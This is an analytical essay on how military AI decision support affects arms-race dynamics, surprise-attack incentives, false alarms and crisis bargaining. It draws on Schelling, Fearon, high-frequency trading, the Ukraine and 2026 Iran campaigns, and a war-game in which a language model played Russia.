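In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the logic of racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, but both sides end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing have the payoffs wrong because they underrate the catastrophic risks and overrate what the winner gets. If racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, a government does best to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but find such certainty implausible,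 partly because each side's conduct influences the other's.

Both of these papers concern AI far more powerful than today's targeting tools, and the hope of world domination and the fear of losing control of the machine only partly apply to a planning tool. The disagreement about China's motives still applies, and in Richardson's terms it is about whether k or g matters more. If the PLA buys AI mainly because the Pentagon does, American restraint could slow both sides. If it buys AI mainly for its own reasons, such as Beijing's goal for 2030 or the wish to offset American strength at sea, restraint would give up an advantage for little in return. PLA procurement requests are consistent with either explanation.

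The case for a lead in military decision support also has a weakness, because a lead can deter only if the rival believes in it and expects it to last. A rival that can use open-weight models a few months behind the best, and copy better ones, has reason to think it will soon catch up. But a lead in using models may last much longer than a lead in the models themselves, and Maven's record in Iran shows such a lead more persuasively than any benchmark.

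### The term "arms race"

Some critics reject the word "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to human-level AI is under way, even though the rhetoric has shifted in that direction. For them, a race needs a defined end state. Countries compete over economic growth, but nobody wins a "GDP race". By that standard, the competition in decision-support software is not a race either, because no version of Maven would end it.

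In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger, argued that spending on military AI was too small to qualify as an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals who build up their forces at an abnormal rate in response to each other. Scharre also compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that armies adopt because everyone does. Spending has risen a good deal since then. The 2027 request for Maven and its companion system would still be well under 1 percent of the American defence budget, though it is only one of many AI items in that budget.

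The objection is fair about spending, but more of the danger remains than it suggests. Rivals can react to each other's moves without spending much, and their willingness to give up safety for speed depends on how close they think the race is, whatever they spend. Scharre himself warned that officials who believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

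## Decision time when both sides plan faster

Speed in war matters mostly relative to the enemy's speed. Suppose an army takes six hours to find a mobile missile launcher, choose a weapon and fire, and the enemy moves its launchers every four hours. Most of the army's strikes will hit empty ground. If decision-support software cuts the six hours to two, the army begins to destroy launchers, while the enemy, still needing six hours, keeps firing at places the army has left. Military writers call this getting inside the opponent's decision loop. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

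If the enemy gets equally good software, it too can fire within two hours. Both armies then have to move their launchers every hour or so, and neither hits more of the other's launchers than it did when both were slower. Neither can slow down alone, because its launchers would become easy targets. Officers on both sides have two hours to notice a mistake instead of six.

Equal gains in speed do not always cancel out. A launcher crew needs some minimum time to pack up and drive away, perhaps 30 minutes. If both armies can find and hit a launcher in 20 minutes, moving no longer protects either side's launchers, and whichever army fires first loses fewer of them. Equal speed can therefore lead to a stalemate or give both armies a strong reason to shoot first, depending on whether crews can move before they are hit.

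### A measured speed race

The best measurements of a two-sided speed race come from finance. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies firms whose computers trade within thousandths of a second. One example is a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices move together over an hour but not over a millisecond. When the futures price rises, only the fastest firm profits, by selling the future and buying the fund before the fund's price catches up.

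The median length of these openings fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011 as firms bought faster equipment, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The profitability of the openings stayed constant, so the firms had raised the speed each needed to win without changing how much there was to win.

The arms race for speed continued afterwards. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2022), estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. They found about one race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. No person can decide that quickly, so the firms leave the decisions to programs. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that the arms race also gives firms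 a reason to sacrifice robust code for speed, the same trade-off Armstrong and colleagues modelled for AI developers.

Their remedy was for exchanges to run an auction at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Orders arriving within the same interval would compete on price, so a one-millisecond lead would rarely be worth anything.

Trading supports the idea that equal speed can cancel an advantage and still leave everyone less time to decide. In other ways it is a poor guide to war. Price movements keep creating new openings, so a firm that loses one race can enter another a minute later, whereas an army that loses may be unable to continue. Trading firms also can't destroy each other's computers by trading first. Travel time limits the pace of war too, since an aircraft two hours from its target will take two hours to get there whatever software its headquarters uses. And a regulator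 can slow every firm on an exchange equally and at the same time, but no authority can do that to two rival states.

Wars are also much harder to measure. Aquilina and colleagues could identify the losers of each race because exchanges record failed orders, but armies don't publish lists of attacks they abandoned because the enemy moved first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a military crisis, unlike in trading, one side might strike to avoid being second. The economist Thomas Schelling's classic analysis of this danger, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asks whether two sides that both prefer peace could still go to war because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. His example is a householder who meets a burglar at night when both have guns. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about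 to.

A small game shows when that happens. Each side can wait or strike, and both have the same payoffs, given below.

| This side's choice | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 4 |

Both sides do best if both wait. But a side that waits while its rival strikes gets nothing, and it would have got 4 by striking too. Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. Striking is the better choice when

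8 − 4p > 10 − 10p, or p > 1/3.

Comparing two losses gives the same answer more quickly. A side that strikes a rival that would have waited loses 10 − 8 = 2, and a side that waits while its rival strikes loses 4 − 0 = 4. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called such a threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His version had only three outcomes, with no separate payoff for a simultaneous attack, but the reasoning is the same.

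AI decision support could change either loss. It makes a first strike more valuable if it finds more of the rival's launchers, and it makes the rival's strike less damaging if it gives earlier warning and helps units disperse.

| Effect of AI | Loss from striking needlessly | Loss from waiting when the rival strikes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Striking a side that waits is worth 9 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
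| Waiting is worth 3 even if the rival strikes | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both changes together | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A government that puts the chance of an attack at one in four should wait without AI but strike with the offensive tool. With the protective tool, it should strike only if it puts the chance at two in three or higher. If one package has both effects, the threshold for striking in this example is higher than without AI. The numbers are invented, and a stronger offensive effect would reverse this result.

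The game also allows a comparison between one side having the tool and both having it. Suppose countries A and B both prefer to wait, but each might attack anyway because of a misjudgement, a rebellious commander or a technical fault. Both know the chances, which are 25 percent for A and 15 percent for B. Without AI, both thresholds are 1/3, so both wait. If only A gets the offensive tool, its threshold falls to 1/5, but B's 15 percent is still below that, so both still wait. If B then gets the same tool, its threshold also falls to 1/5, below A's 25 percent. B now does best to strike, and A, anticipating this, strikes too.

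In this case parity causes a war that a one-sided lead did not, but that result depends on the starting point. If A's chance of an unplanned attack had been 15 percent and B's 25 percent, A's lead alone would have been enough to start the war, and B's catching up would have made no difference. If both countries had the protective tool, both would wait with either starting point.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) showed that fear doesn't build up step by step between players who calculate like this. If the basic chances of attack are below both thresholds, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike, so fear doesn't grow. If one of them is above a threshold, both sides strike at once. He thought fear could build up between people who act from nervousness. The householder's trembling hand frightens the burglar, whose own hand starts to tremble, and the chance of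 a shot rises with each reaction.

Ellsberg used his threshold to criticise a proposal of his time to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added a good deal to an American first strike but little to American retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. Both countries' thresholds would therefore have fallen. A targeting system that depends on a few exposed servers has the same weakness, since it is most useful to a commander who acts before the enemy can cut the connection. Ellsberg instead favoured measures that protect the ability to retaliate without making a first strike much more effective, such as putting missiles on submarines.

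### False alarms

Schelling found that even calculating players can frighten each other step by step if they depend on imperfect warning systems. Radar operators may mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, changing how much evidence they require before raising the alarm reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely sensibly requires less evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" because of a false alarm. Its rival sees this danger and requires less evidence too.

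The increases in risk may shrink or grow with each round of the loop, much as in Richardson's equations. Suppose each side responds to a one-percentage-point rise in the other's risk of a mistaken attack by accepting a half-point rise in its own. If A's risk first rises by one point, B's rises by half a point, then A's by a quarter, and so on, until A's has risen by about 1.3 points in total and B's by about 0.7. If each side responded by more than a full point, the risks would keep growing until something else stopped them.

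Even without this loop, a small daily risk adds up over a crisis. If a warning system has, for illustration, a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 14 percent (1 − 0.995^30). With two independent systems, one on each side, it rises to about 26 percent (1 − 0.995^60).

Parity does not necessarily add much risk, because a country without AI still has a warning system. Suppose the older system has a false alarm on 1 percent of days and the AI system on 0.5 percent. If one side uses AI and the other uses the older system, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 36 percent. If the second side also switches to AI, the chance falls to about 26 percent. The effect depends on whether the new system makes fewer errors than the one it replaces, and no government publishes those error rates.

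The two systems' false alarms may also not be independent. If both militaries use models with similar training, the same unusual event, such as a failed satellite launch, might cause a false alarm in both. False alarms would then coincide more often, and the chance of at least one in a month could be closer to 14 percent than to 26 percent. But both governments would be alarmed at the same time, so neither could rely on the other to stay calm.

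A false alarm matters only if somebody acts on it, and people can refuse to, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. How seriously to take an alarm depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of a real attack is 0.1 percent on any day, and the system would detect 95 percent of attacks. With a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, only about 16 percent of alarms are real. If AI halves the false alarm rate, that share rises to about 28 percent.

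A better warning system can give a government more reason to strike after a single alarm. In the game above, an alarm from the original system has a 16 percent chance of being real, which is below every threshold, so the government would do best to ignore it. The improved system gives half as many false alarms, so each alarm is more convincing, with a 28 percent chance of being real. The government should still wait if its threshold is 1/3, but not if offensive AI has lowered the threshold to 1/5. Ellsberg noted more generally that when the threshold is low, a strike can seem reasonable even on "highly ambiguous" evidence, which every warning system produces from time to time.

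Governments can reduce the danger by protecting their forces so that they need not react to an alarm at once. *Air Force Magazine*'s December 1960 introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

Schelling also wrote that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements in its rival's alert system, because a rival with poor warning is more frightened and more likely to make a mistake. His argument supports parity in warning but not in targeting, so it is hard to act on when the same software does both. He added that some improvements in warning are harmful overall because they lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

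### Flash war and the case for more time

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and regained most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other. The term "flash war", which Paul Scharre helped to popularise, extends this idea to armed conflict. If an American system misread a Chinese exercise, for example, it could set off a rapid chain of warnings and countermoves. Each response might be reasonable on its own, but together they could produce a battle before any leader understood what had started it.

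*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, argues that using AI for ordinary military tasks may shorten the time for decisions and so make miscalculation more likely in a crisis. It also warns that AI recommendations whose reasoning commanders cannot see may bias them towards acting. The danger could spread to nuclear weapons because nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, command posts or missile launchers.

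In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) explains how speed might affect leaders before any fighting starts. A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons might prepare to launch them on warning, or give subordinates advance authority to fire them. The fear would be enough to cause this even if war had not become much faster. Hypersonic missiles can also make leaders hurry, but Horowitz thinks AI is different because people under pressure can also hand their judgement over to it. Hurried people tend to rely on intuition rather than slow reasoning, and deadlines may also affect the advice that language models give.

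A flash war in the strict sense is unlikely with decision support, because a person still has to approve each step and the exchange can go no faster than the slowest of these people. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully they review what they approve. A single officer reviewing targets as fast as Maven can recommend them would have only a few seconds for each and could do little more than click. A crisis that gets out of hand over two days, with tired staff approving most of what they see, is more plausible than one that does so in two minutes.

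Horowitz also gives the case against. A system that recognises a missile launch sooner "could buy back time" for the leader who has to respond, and that leader may then think more carefully. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reasons not to use unreliable software for the gravest decisions. War plans in nuclear-armed states already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not be wholly new to them. He concludes that no empirical evidence settles the matter.

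Much of the disagreement is about how much time a government has to decide. That time is how long its rival's attack takes from first preparation to impact, minus the time the government needs to detect and understand the preparations, minus the time it needs to carry out a response. AI can shorten all three. The following table gives invented cases, in hours.

| Who has AI | Rival's attack takes | Detecting and understanding it | Carrying out a response | Left for deciding |
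|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 48 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| This side only | 48 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Rival only | 24 | 20 | 10 | None (6 too few) |
| Both, and planning is most of an attack | 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Both, and moving forces is most of an attack | 40 | 6 | 6 | 28 |

If only one side has the tools, it has plenty of time to decide, while its rival may have none. A government in that position has the strongest reasons to strike early or delegate authority, so a one-sided lead can be dangerous for the leader too. When the rival catches up, it gains time and the leader loses some. Whether both sides end up with more time than before AI depends on how much of an attack consists of work that software can speed up. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive regardless of the attacker's software, so earlier detection clearly benefits the defender. Planning takes up much more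 of the total time in a cyberattack, or in an air campaign with aircraft already in position, so the flash-war argument is stronger in those cases.

The subtraction does not account for who gets the hours that software saves. Horowitz's argument holds only if the leader gets them. A headquarters could use them to recheck its evidence, but it could also plan more strikes.

### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is the closest thing to a test with fast software on both sides. Ukrainian units use Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared map, and GIS Arta, which assigns targets to nearby artillery. Russian units use systems such as Strelets to pass targets from scouts to guns. Much of this is ordinary networking rather than AI, though both armies have added software that recognises vehicles in drone video. Press reports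 in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to about one minute. That figure has not been independently verified, and there is no comparable figure for Russia.

Faster targeting did not give either army in Ukraine a quick victory. Soldiers on both sides learned to move guns soon after firing, travel in small groups and stay under cover, and from late 2022 the front moved slowly for years. This is roughly what one would expect if equal speed on both sides cancels out. The conflict offers less support for the idea of a flash war. It grew in range and scope, but the most important steps came slowly enough for leaders to consider them. The US government argued for months before it let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia in November 2024. Russia announced a broader policy on nuclear use that September and approved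 it in November.

Software may have had little to do with either result. Cheap drones, minefields and shortages of shells and soldiers alone could explain the slow front. Ukraine also relied on American and European intelligence, so the two armies were not equally equipped. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not disarm Russia by striking first, which removes the main fear in Schelling's game. The nuclear rivals, Russia and the United States, were trying not to fight each other. Both armies got most of their software after the invasion had begun, so the war cannot show how it affects a crisis in which neither side has attacked.

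The American campaign against Iran in 2026 looks more like a case of only one side moving fast. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours after the attack began on 28 February, and about 900 of those strikes came within 12 hours, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. NDTV also reports that the time from detecting a target to striking it had fallen from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, died in the opening attack. A weaker government has to fear this kind of opening because it can lose its leader before it has organised a response.

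The American advantage in speed did not end the war with Iran. Nearly nine months later, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Iran was still attacking American forces in the region under the leadership of Khamenei's son, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". An advantage in speed can therefore be real in battle without producing a settlement, which weakens Karp's claim that it makes an adversary obsolete.

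The campaign also suggests that the time software saves may not go to reviewing targets. Feldstein said that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor reports that media accounts, citing American officials, blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

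Hurried people made such errors before AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many such deaths come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation. All this shows that a military with a large advantage in speed may use it to carry out more strikes rather than to deliberate longer. It does not disprove Horowitz's claim about early warning, because the United States chose when to attack and was not responding to an alarm.

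It is unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Newsmax only assumed that it had played a central part. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that credits AI "in part" for the first day's total. Later figures suggest that preparation mattered a great deal. NDTV gives a total of just over 2,000 targets after six days, which implies only about 200 a day after the first. CSIS, as quoted by Newsmax, put the pace at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Planners usually draw up the target list for an opening attack well in advance, so the first day's total is better evidence of how many aircraft and missiles were ready than of how fast software can find new targets.

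The contrast with Ukraine has other weaknesses. Israel took part in the attack, so the results do not reflect American software alone. The United States also had far more aircraft, satellites and precision weapons than Iran, and would have had them without Maven. Outsiders do not know what software Iran's commanders used, and Iran may have had help. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* links to a report in which unnamed sources said that Russia was sharing information on American targets with Tehran. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to answer a first strike with. In a war between the United States and China, unlike in either of these cases, both sides would have nuclear weapons, and either government might act much earlier or much more cautiously as a result.

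## Whether better forecasts on both sides help rivals settle

A military staff that uses a tool to simulate a war a thousand times gets a forecast of how often it would win. If two rival governments both had good forecasts, they should roughly agree on how a war between them would end. They could then divide what they are disputing to reflect that expected outcome, without fighting. This is the best argument that parity in decision support makes war less likely. It follows from a well-known model of bargaining between states, but it holds only under conditions that military forecasts often fail to meet.

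### A deal that both sides prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the result they expect from fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as a stretch of sea, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If A would win with probability p, fighting is worth p − 0.1 to A, so A will accept any share above that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − 0.1 to B, so B will let A have up to p + 0.1. If both believe that p is 0.5, both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to a war. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range.

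The range can disappear when the two sides disagree about p. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.65, while B puts A's chance at 0.40. A demands at least 0.55 and B offers at most 0.50, so no deal is possible. In this model, a deal exists unless A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.20 here. Forecasts that narrowed the gap from 0.25 to 0.20 or less would make a deal possible again.

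AI might also lower the losses each side expects from war, for example by keeping soldiers away from the front. If each side expects to lose only 0.05, the permitted difference shrinks to 0.10. The next table shows both effects together when A's true chance of winning is 0.52.

| Who has an accurate forecast | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Difference | Deal if war costs 0.10 each? | Deal if war costs 0.05 each? |
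|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No | No |
| A only | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| B only | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 | Yes | No |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In this example, one accurate forecast is enough for the rivals to settle when they expect heavy losses from war, but both sides need one when they expect light losses. It is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower those losses. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, applies the bargaining model to military AI and notes that it can spare a side's own forces but can also destroy more of the enemy's, which increases the losses from war. He points to Ukraine, where drones on both sides have contributed to a war of attrition. In the model, though, settlement depends on the losses governments expect before the fighting starts.

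The table assumes that both sides begin too optimistic. If one side underrates its chances while the other overrates its own, giving an accurate forecast only to the first can prevent a settlement. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.70, but A estimates it at 0.50 and B estimates it at 0.40. If war would cost each side 0.10, a deal exists as long as A's estimate is no more than 0.20 above B's. Here the difference is 0.10, so they can settle. If only A gets an accurate forecast, the difference grows to 0.30 and the deal disappears. It becomes possible again if B gets an accurate forecast too.

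Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia resembles this case. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1. A Russian staff with equally good information might have advised the Tsar to compromise, as most historians think Japan was willing to do.

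### What each side keeps secret

Japan could not simply tell Russia how strong it was. The Russians would have suspected a bluff, since any government gains from looking strong when it bargains. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with an AI forecast has the same problem. To convince a rival, it would have to reveal the data and the war plan behind the forecast, and the rival could still suspect that the government had chosen the most flattering of many simulations. Lindsay argues that miscalculation becomes more likely if AI adds to military power in ways that depend on secrecy and surprise. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) go further in *Causes of War*, finding that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

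Equally good software does not lead to equal forecasts. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, but rival staffs have different information. An American system can use accurate data on American missile stocks but has to estimate how well Chinese crews are trained, and a Chinese system has the opposite problem. If both governments are hiding strengths, each forecast will be too favourable to the side that made it, and the two will be further apart than either staff realises. If both are hiding weaknesses, each side will underrate its own chances, and a deal will be easier to find. Better algorithms would not remove either error, because they would not supply the facts each side is hiding.

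Language models can also disagree when they have the same facts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the war with Iran as it unfolded. On 27 February, the day before the American attack, the models generally recognised that the situation was moving towards open conflict, but they differed in how much weight they gave to the remaining diplomatic signals. Even a single model can give inconsistent answers. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave a model imaginary cases for military intervention and ran each one 100 times. When the case stated a high chance of victory, the model gave higher scores for invading on average, but the scores also varied more between identical runs. These experiments suggest that two staffs using the same product could get different advice, but neither asked a language model who would win a war, so they are only indirect evidence about the forecasts in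 Fearon's model.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that wars and military crises between states are so rare that a forecasting model has few patterns to learn from. A war between the United States and China would have no close precedent. Neil Renic, of the University of New South Wales, considers whether AI could estimate the prospects of success and escalation when a government is deciding whether to use force. He thinks optimism about this is largely misplaced, because some of the uncertainty in war is permanent.

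However, the bargaining model requires only that the two sides' forecasts agree, even if they are wrong. If both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.5, they can still settle on a division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9. Two armies may share such errors if their AI models descend from the same open-weight model or were distilled from the same teacher. The deal would avoid war as long as nobody discovered the mistake.

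Rivals may also act to spoil each other's forecasts. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that states want to avoid costly wars but also want better terms, so they have reason to create uncertainty, for instance by moving forces at random or keeping programmes secret. Contrary to the case for parity, its author expects better prediction to reduce the risk of war between a great power that has the technology and a small one that doesn't, but not to change the risk much between two great powers that both have it. This expectation assumes that a great power can hide about as well as its rival can predict, which may be true for plans and software but is less likely for fleets and airfields.

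The best measured parallel to better forecasts on both sides is satellite reconnaissance. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared the ownership of reconnaissance satellites with military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. States with satellites were significantly less likely to be in disputes with many casualties. Early and Gartzke explain in a Lowy Institute article that satellites make it harder to surprise an enemy and so harder to invade one successfully. According to Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, satellites gave both Cold War rivals an unprecedented amount of information about each other and ended the shortage of intelligence that had marked the early Cold War. American satellite photographs helped to dispel a mistaken belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

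CSIS similarly argues that AI algorithms that reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence. The satellite findings support this claim for software that detects preparations for an attack. They are less informative about software that forecasts who would win, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has but not how well a crew will fight. States that can afford satellites are also unusual in other ways, some of which may explain why they had fewer bloody disputes.

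### An AI that played Russia

A war-game can forecast a war only if someone plays the enemy realistically. Staffs usually ask their own experts to do it, which is slow and depends on who is available. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried a language model instead. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game and what the participants thought of it.

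Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. ChatGPT 4.0, an off-the-shelf product that was no longer OpenAI's newest, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by Northern Fleet warships, anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The game lasted five turns. In each round, the NATO players had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority, and the model then had to produce a single national decision for Russia. The institute's prompt gave different weights to Russian institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily. It also penalized escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

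The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the result credible. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged video footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The participants thought this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable force resembled real Russian behaviour. It also divided them. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others worried about losing the public argument.

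The model portrayed Russia's leaders much less convincingly. Its simulated Russia never made a direct nuclear threat, never proposed a private call between heads of state and never acted disproportionately. The experts described Russian decisions as more volatile than this, and said that avoiding humiliation often matters more to Moscow than material gains and losses. One compared Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken. The simulated Russia was also too efficient, with none of the real country's corruption, supply problems or bad internal reporting. It also got some facts wrong. It cited a convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" that the convention does not provide for, and it offered Poland better terms on gas shipments, though Russia makes no such shipments.

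Part of this came from the prompt rather than the model. Wolfe notes that the escalation penalty rewarded caution and that the prompt described Russia as a set of institutions, with no profile of Putin's appetite for risk. It also left out Russian military intelligence as a separate actor. A better prompt might produce a more volatile Russia, but nobody could say whether that version was more accurate, because the institute judged the game by whether experts found it plausible and had no real Russian decisions to compare it with. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models often predicted opponents accurately but were sometimes badly wrong at the worst moments.

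If a NATO staff used such a game as a forecast, its two main faults would have opposite effects. The game leaves out Russia's supply problems, which would make Russia look stronger than it is and should make NATO cautious. It also assumes that Russia's leaders always weigh costs calmly, which would make Russia look easier to deter and might make NATO too bold.

The second fault can lead to war even if both sides agree on who would win. Suppose A and B both put A's chance at 0.5. A's simulation models B as cautious, so A expects B to give up as much as 0.70 to avoid war, which is 0.2 more than B would expect to lose by fighting. A therefore demands 0.65. But B's leader cares more about humiliation than about losses and will give up only 0.05 more than B would expect to lose, or 0.55 in total. B rejects the demand, and they fight. Fearon makes this point against Blainey, arguing that governments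 can misjudge each other's willingness to fight without disagreeing about strength.

A tool might help more by telling a government how much it would itself gain from winning. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which each side decides how far to escalate before it concedes. If neither concedes in time, a disaster occurs and both get nothing. A side that concedes gets 1, and its rival gets 1 plus the benefit of winning. Each side has only a private estimate of its own benefit. Better information spreads these estimates out without changing their average, because some governments learn that they have little to gain and others learn that they have a lot.

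Under their formulas, if both sides' estimates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the crisis ends peacefully about 84 percent of the time. If better information spreads them between 0 and 1, the figure rises to about 87 percent. It rises because a crisis ends as soon as one side gives way, so a government learning that it has little to gain affects the outcome more than one learning that it has a lot to gain. The size of the prize matters more than what either side learns, since the chance of peace is only about 62 percent when the benefits are between 1 and 2.

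In this model, if the rivals start out alike, a small improvement in one side's forecasts raises the chance of peace by about half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out different, a small improvement for only one side can make peace less likely. The result supports parity, but it concerns forecasts of what each side wants, whereas military planning software is mostly built to forecast who would win.

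### When a lead is about to vanish

Rivals can still go to war when their forecasts agree perfectly. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, show that in a wide range of models where either side can start a war, optimism on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. One reason war can occur without it is that two governments may both know of a deal they prefer to fighting, yet be unable to trust each other to keep it because no higher authority can enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

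The advantage of a surprise attack can rule out a settlement even when both sides have perfect forecasts. Suppose A would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and war costs each side 0.10. A division is stable only if neither side would gain by attacking to break it. Fearon shows that a stable division exists as long as the advantage of going first, here 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, is smaller than the two sides' combined costs, 0.20. Now suppose AI targeting adds 0.08 to an attacker's chance of winning. If only A has it, the advantage of going first is 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18, and stable deals remain. If B gets it too, A's chance when attacked falls to 0.37, the advantage grows to 0.26, and no stable deal is left. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every stable deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders saw a great advantage in striking first, he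 finds none who reasoned that this made war unavoidable. The advantage began to concern them only late in the crisis, and they still had to weigh it against the political damage of attacking first. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the range of stable deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

The second version matters more when one rival is catching up. Suppose the stake brings its owner a benefit of 1 every year, and governments value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so all the benefits together are worth 10. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, but will have a 50 percent chance from next year, once it has matched B's software. War would do B damage worth 1, a tenth of the total, as before.

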